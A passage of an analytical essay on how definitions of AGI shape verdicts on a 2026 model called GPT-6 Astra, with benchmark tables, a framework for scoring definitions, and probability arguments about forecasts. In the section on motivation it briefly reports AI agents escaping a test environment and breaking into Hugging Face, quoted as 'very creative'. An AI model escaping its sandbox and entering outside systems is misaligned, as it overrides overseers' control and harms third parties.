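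AGENT-bot is not evidence that general intelligence requires feelings either, because it would work just as well without them. Mumuni and Mumuni face a related difficulty because they call the capacity for subjective experience essential to general intelligence, but also say that such experience distinguishes "Strong AI" from AGI. Both accounts give better reasons to require the functions that feelings serve in people, such as signalling damage, than to require feelings themselves.

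Language can make up for some experiences a person lacks. Someone blind from birth can learn that red is closer to orange than to blue, and can use colour words sensibly. This shows that not every concept needs an experience of its own, but it doesn't prove that text alone is enough, because blind people have other senses to ground other words. A tester could check whether AGENT-bot's symbols depend on the world by making the squares cold and the triangles mild, then seeing whether it learns to treat them differently. Šprogar's signal-prediction tests examine a simpler version of the same ability.

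| Property | Case it excludes | Available test | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting memory and learning | An agent that starts from scratch every day | Teach tasks in sequence and measure forgetting and transfer | Molaison remained intelligent without forming new memories of events |
| Economy of data and energy | A system that is broad only because it has seen nearly everything | Measure the data and energy needed to reach a given level | Bach's version excludes humans, and energy use is mainly a cost |
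| Creating new explanations | A program that only searches for ways to meet a fixed standard | Set open problems and ask for the reasons behind the answer | Many people never produce a new explanation |
| A body | A system that knows the world only from descriptions | Give a robot a job in an unfamiliar kitchen | Nolan wrote prize-winning work with almost no control of his body |
| Grounded meaning | A program whose symbols mean something only to its users | Change what the signals stand for and see whether the system adapts | A phone with a camera seems to qualify |
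| Felt states | A machine that acts intelligently but feels nothing | None for the feelings themselves, only for the jobs they do | AGENT-bot would behave the same without them |

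## How the choice of conditions changes verdicts and forecasts

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). He left readers to decide for themselves but added, "I think we're there" (Constantin, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Several experts disagreed, mostly because they had different ideas of what AGI requires.

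### The claims and the objections

Brockman's claim was quite hedged. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), Brockman replied that the term no longer had anything to do with the company's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a guiding idea.

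In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but it hadn't happened that way. He cares whether a system can learn and adapt to what its user needs, and he considers it a detail whether the system remembers by changing its weights or by writing notes on a scratchpad. Hendrycks and colleagues would disagree, since they think notes can hide a lack of memory.

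OpenAI has also used two definitions. Its charter's definition is about economically valuable work, while the one Constantin cites requires only that systems be "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that both have serious flaws. The charter's definition puts economic productivity above qualities such as care and ethical judgement, and the other doesn't specify which humans the systems must be smarter than, at what, or with what tools. She doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. But the lack of a definition is a reason to withhold judgement, since it counts equally against saying that Astra is AGI and saying that it isn't.

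Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he was very confident that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He was assuming that AGI must match all human cognitive abilities. If it only has to match almost all of them, as Chen and colleagues propose, Astra could qualify even if Walsh is right.

Huang gave no definition in September, but he had made a similar claim in March using a specific one. As Fortune (2026) reports, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI could start a technology company and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Huang said that AI could already do so, and pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. Few AI researchers accept this test. One problem is that a single lucky success, such as an app that went viral, would pass it, however many other AI-run businesses had failed. Huxiu, for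 example, describes a San Francisco shop run by an AI that fell behind on the rent, approved leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in its first four months.

Huang also had a financial interest in the answer. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. This is a reason to want evidence beyond his own statement, though it doesn't show that he is wrong.

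The critics have also been inconsistent about their conditions. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes Gary Marcus's complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". It then points out that Marcus helped write the definition with ten cognitive domains, but responded to Huang with ten tasks from a bet instead. Forrester, a consultancy, thinks several of these tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI.

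The Huxiu article argues that the disagreement itself shows that AGI hasn't arrived, because the arguments would stop if it had. Astra presumably doesn't clearly meet every rival definition, since that would leave little to argue about. But it could meet one good definition even if it fails, or hasn't been tested on, another that somebody else prefers.

### What the tests of Astra covered

The AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. The main scores are below.

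| Test | What it involves | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Working out unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Jobs done by typing commands to a computer | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Very hard questions from many subjects | 57.2% |
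| AutomationBench | Office processes with many steps | 41.4% |

These percentages are hard to turn into a verdict because most of them don't compare Astra with people. Experts in many different fields wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, and nobody is an expert in all of them, so a score of 57.2% is better than it sounds. A score of 41.4% on office processes could be a much worse result if an ordinary office worker would get 90%.

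The AGI Society says there is no generally accepted test for AGI. Many of the proposals it lists are much older than Astra, including Turing's imitation game, the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must produce something its designers can't explain, and an employment test suggested by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson. For the first two, the AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. It also notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some other dimensions that researchers consider part of general intelligence.

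The comparison also includes Marcus's preferred list of ten tasks, which he drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They would consider success at eight of the ten strong evidence of generality. This standard resembles the cluster view of concepts, since no single task is essential.

The AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. A few days after the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. An internal model more capable than Astra had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it. This is evidence of what OpenAI's models can do together, but Astra can't be credited with finding the proof. A conjunction requires one system to meet all the conditions, as with the five programs in a box.

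### Astra and the five conditions

| Condition | Verdict on Astra | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Meets it | FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 |
| Human level or above | Depends on the tasks and the reliability required | Excellent at mathematics, uneven at professional work |
| Acts rationally | Meets it in closed games, less clear elsewhere | Fewer actions than people on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Forms goals | Meets it for subgoals and inferred goals | Tools and plans it devised for games |
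| Is motivated | Not tested | None of the scores above bears on it |

The verdict on reasoning is the easiest to reach. A score of 97.6% on research-level mathematics cannot be luck, and a general failure to reason would be very hard to reconcile with the ARC-AGI-3 results. Someone who agrees with Block that the inner process matters as well as the answers could still object.

Human-level performance is harder to judge, partly because the term doesn't specify how reliable a system must be. Huxiu reports that Astra can work alone on jobs of up to about 12 hours if it only has to succeed half the time, but only up to 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time. A 50% success rate may be enough for a mathematician looking for a proof, because a computer can check the result and little is lost when an attempt fails, but it probably isn't enough for a company running its payroll. The reliability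 required can therefore matter as much as the choice of people and tasks.

The economic version of the condition remains untested. EconoTimes (2026) points out that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of real work from dozens of occupations. The omission is surprising given how OpenAI's charter defines AGI. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model handles demanding professional work with "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment", but this compares it with other models and doesn't show that it outperforms people.

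The best evidence on rational action comes from ARC Prize. When its reasoning was kept, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the typical person who completed the level. But these games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, while office work involves vague instructions and colleagues who don't always reply. We can't tell from Astra's low AutomationBench score alone whether it chooses bad means to its ends in such settings or just misreads screens and loses track of what it has done.

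ARC Prize also gives a good example of Astra forming subgoals. In an additional set-up that let it run code, Astra built its own tools for each game. In one maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one to handle combat, then one to model the guards' patrols, and finally one to check its predictions against what happened. Nobody told it to write these programs, but they all served the goal of winning the game, which the tester had set. If the condition requires goal autonomy, these programs are not evidence that Astra meets it.

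Motivation is the condition with the least evidence. Unruly behaviour, which people sometimes treat as a sign of independent motives, can also serve a goal that somebody else set. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brockman told Stratechery that the AI had done "very creative things" to get out. The escape shows a disposition to keep going when something is in the way, but the agents were still pursuing a goal they had been given.

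OpenAI doesn't want its systems to meet the strictest version of the motivational conditions. Brockman said in the same interview that human judgement, oversight and control must be maintained forever. A system could have final goals of its own and still accept human control, but a company that intends to keep control has little reason to let its models choose their final goals. If AGI requires goal autonomy, OpenAI is trying to build something that isn't AGI, so Brockman must be using a definition without that requirement.

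Models released since Astra have strengthened the first verdict. GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 all scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. A gap may remain even in the ARC-AGI-3 games, because ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve them in the standard set-up, where Astra did much worse. None of these newer results provides evidence about final goals or motivation, because people supplied the goal in each case.

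Before Astra came out, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had objected in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that claims like these confuse benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. This objection is stronger against the human-level verdict than against the reasoning verdict, because a difficult proof is an achievement wherever it is produced, whereas doing well on a sample of office tasks matters mainly if it predicts results in actual offices.

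### A framework for judging the definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, which Aguilera Briones published in June 2026, proposes a way to compare the definitions themselves. The framework, DAF-AGI, treats a definition of AGI as a possible public standard, one that independent people could use to settle whether a system qualifies. It scores each definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

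1. Operationalizability: could competent people turn it into a test and agree on the result?
2. Generality: does it require breadth, over a range of tasks fixed before anyone sees the scores?
3. Autonomy: does it state whether the system must set its own goals?
4. Comparison: does it specify the standard, such as which humans?
5. Stability: will the same rule give comparable verdicts over time?

A definition scores high on the autonomy criterion if it explicitly requires AGI to set its own goals or explicitly counts following instructions as enough. A definition that doesn't mention the subject scores low, because an evaluator wouldn't know whether to count work that a system did only because someone asked. OpenAI's charter gets a partial score because it includes the word "autonomous" but no way to check for autonomy.

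Aguilera Briones sorts definitions of AGI into five families by what they count as an achievement, adds a sixth position that rejects any threshold, and gives no overall score.

| Family, with the example scored | Test | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance: beats humans at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic: OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
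| Levels: DeepMind's levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychometric: the ten cognitive domains | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Skill acquisition: Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| No threshold: AGI is too value-laden to define once and for all | Low | – | – | – | – |

The framework then tests a typical arrival claim against each family of definitions, namely that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under the performance definition, and only if you accept the chosen tasks as broad enough. The systems ranked as "Emerging" on DeepMind's levels and did not qualify under the psychometric and skill-acquisition definitions. The claim remained undecided under the economic definition because nobody had shown that the systems could replace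 workers across the economy.

Aguilera Briones objects that the claim uses the same standard as the psychometric definition, a well-educated adult, but drops the requirement that a system match that adult across all ten domains. The comparison still sounds demanding, though a system could meet it by matching the adult in only some domains.

A supporter of the claim can reply that the other definitions require the wrong things. On this view, a system that does most of what an educated adult is paid to do shouldn't also need the same kind of long-term memory, or the ability to solve unusual puzzles, to count as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* accepts that this reply has some force, but treats it as an argument for choosing one definition over another. The supporter should make that argument openly instead of announcing that AGI has arrived as if the definition were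 settled.

These verdicts rest on sources from 2024 and 2025, so they don't apply to Astra. The skill-acquisition verdict is the most out of date. It relied on the best entry in a 2025 competition, which solved 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, whereas Astra nearly saturated that benchmark's successor, a set of games. Even so, ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and doesn't claim that success at these games establishes this. The psychometric verdict can't be updated without a published score for a 2026 model, and the economic verdict remains open without a GDPval result. A claim that Astra is AGI would therefore still pass most easily under a performance definition, but the other definitions no longer rule it out as clearly as they did.

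The framework's second part is an audit of who controls a definition. It covers who wrote the definition, who benefits from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has passed, whether outsiders can check or appeal the verdict, and who can change the rules. The audit doesn't produce a score, because a definition can be good even if its author profits from it. For example, DeepMind builds the kind of systems that its levels rate, but the levels still do well on generality and autonomy.

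Aguilera Briones is concerned about countries that adopt definitions of general AI written elsewhere. The Latin American countries in one index account for about 6.6% of the world's economic output but receive only 1.12% of global investment in AI. Their governments may regulate "general" AI using a threshold that a foreign company wrote and can revise. Aguilera Briones argues that they needn't write their own threshold but should be able to examine one, dispute it and refuse later changes, which seems right.

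Aguilera Briones chose the framework's definitions, scored them and wrote the arrival claim, and nobody has checked whether other people would give the same scores. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this in the paper, along with a professional interest in having governments adopt the approach. The criteria also suit one purpose, settling public disputes. Someone writing a safety rule might prefer a definition that triggers too early to one that triggers too late, and a forecaster might accept a crude definition because there is a clear trend to extrapolate.

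### The probability of a conjunction

Suppose that each of five conditions has a 70% chance of being met by the end of 2030. It's tempting to conclude that AGI by then is likely. But if the conditions are independent, the chance that all five will be met is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

or 17%. Two forecasters could therefore agree about every condition and still give very different probabilities for AGI, if one of them requires all five and the other requires just one.

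The conditions might not be independent, though. If *n* conditions have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the most you can say without knowing how they are related is that

max(0, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1)) ≤ P(all *n*) ≤ min(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ).

If five conditions each have a 70% chance of being met, the chance that all five are met can be anywhere from 0 to 70%. It is 70% if all five are met in exactly the same futures. It can be zero if the failures are spread out. Across ten equally likely futures, each condition fails in three, which makes fifteen failures, enough for at least one in every future.

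A more realistic possibility is that the conditions share a cause. Say there is a 60% chance that AI progress will be fast, in which case each condition has a 95% chance of being met. If progress is slow, each has a 32.5% chance. Each condition still has a 70% chance overall, because 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.325 = 0.7. If the conditions are otherwise independent, the chance of all five is

0.6 × 0.95⁵ + 0.4 × 0.325⁵ ≈ 0.47.

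| How the five conditions are related | Chance that all are met |
|---|---|
| They succeed and fail together | 70% |
| They all depend on whether progress is fast | 47% |
| They are independent | 17% |
| Their failures are spread as widely as possible | 0% |

The three capability conditions probably tend to be met together, since a better model will usually reason better, perform better and choose better means. The motivational conditions may be different. If developers and governments respond to more capable systems by letting them decide less for themselves, meeting the capability conditions could make a system less likely to be allowed final goals of its own. The chance of meeting all five conditions could then be lower than the 17% you get by assuming independence.

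Requiring all five conditions also makes the forecast date later, because they are all met only when the last one is. If a forecaster thinks each condition has an even chance of being met by 2030, and the conditions are independent, the chance of all five by 2030 is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Averaging the five median dates would give 2030, which is far too early as a forecast for meeting all five.

A rule that tolerates some failures is much less demanding. If a system has an independent 70% chance of success at each of ten tasks, like the ones Marcus and Brundage listed, it has about a 3% chance of succeeding at all ten but a 38% chance of succeeding at eight or more. This gap explains much of the practical difference between a strict definition and a cluster definition, even when both list the same items.

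### What forecasters have asked about

The forecasting platform Metaculus has a well-known question about when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. It requires a single system that can:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine
- put together a complicated model car, a 1:8 scale Ferrari or something equivalent, from ordinary instructions
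- answer at least 90% of questions correctly on average across a wide range of academic subjects, and at least 75% in every subject
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt

The system also has to be unified enough that it could, for example, explain its answers or describe its progress on the car. This version of the integration requirement is meant to exclude a collection of specialised programs, and the five programs in a box would fail it.

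Because the question requires all four conditions to be met, the model car requirement alone can decide the date. A language model could meet the other three and still leave the question open for years because nobody had connected it to robotic hands good enough to build the car. People who think that AGI needs a body will see this requirement as a strength of the question. Morris and colleagues, whose levels cover only non-physical tasks, would presumably see it as a distraction.

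A second Metaculus question, about "weakly general" AI, sets easier tests. One requires the system to do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. The limit was a sensible way to prevent memorised answers, but modern language models are trained on much of the internet, which contains many SAT papers. Taken literally, the rule could exclude a model that proves new theorems and admit a much weaker one trained on fewer SAT exams.

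Surveys of experts have used broader milestones. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help, was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. These dates are hard to reconcile, because a job consists of tasks, and machines that could do every task should be able to do every job too. The 69-year gap probably shows how much people's answers depend on wording. Respondents may picture small chores when they read "every task" and surgeons or judges when they read "every job".

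The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Its respondents gave machines a 10% chance of reaching the first milestone by 2027. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", gave AI a 35–65% chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three years of rapid progress explain much of this difference, but the wording may too, because "virtually all" allows some exceptions that the survey's "every" rules out.

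The AI Futures Project also uses a narrower milestone, AI that can replace the best human AI researchers. The update reports that all its authors think such AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Singling out this job makes sense because AI that could do it might quickly improve AI at everything else. But the milestone doesn't define AGI, since a system could be a superb AI researcher and still be hopeless at comforting a patient or running a primary school.

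None of these milestones includes a motivational condition. The survey's machines must work without help, and the robot in the Metaculus question must assemble the car autonomously, but these conditions require only operational autonomy, and somebody else could choose every final goal. So the forecasts are about when AI will be able to do certain things and give no direct information about when, or whether, it will want anything.

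If you think AGI needs goals of its own, you can still use forecasts of AI ability, but only as upper limits, because the chance that a system has both the ability and the goals can't be higher than the chance that it has the ability. Suppose you accept a 50% chance that AI will beat experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and a 20% chance that, if it does, it will also set its own final goals by then. Your probability of AGI before 2028 would be 10%. Someone who doesn't require final goals could agree with both estimates and say 50%.
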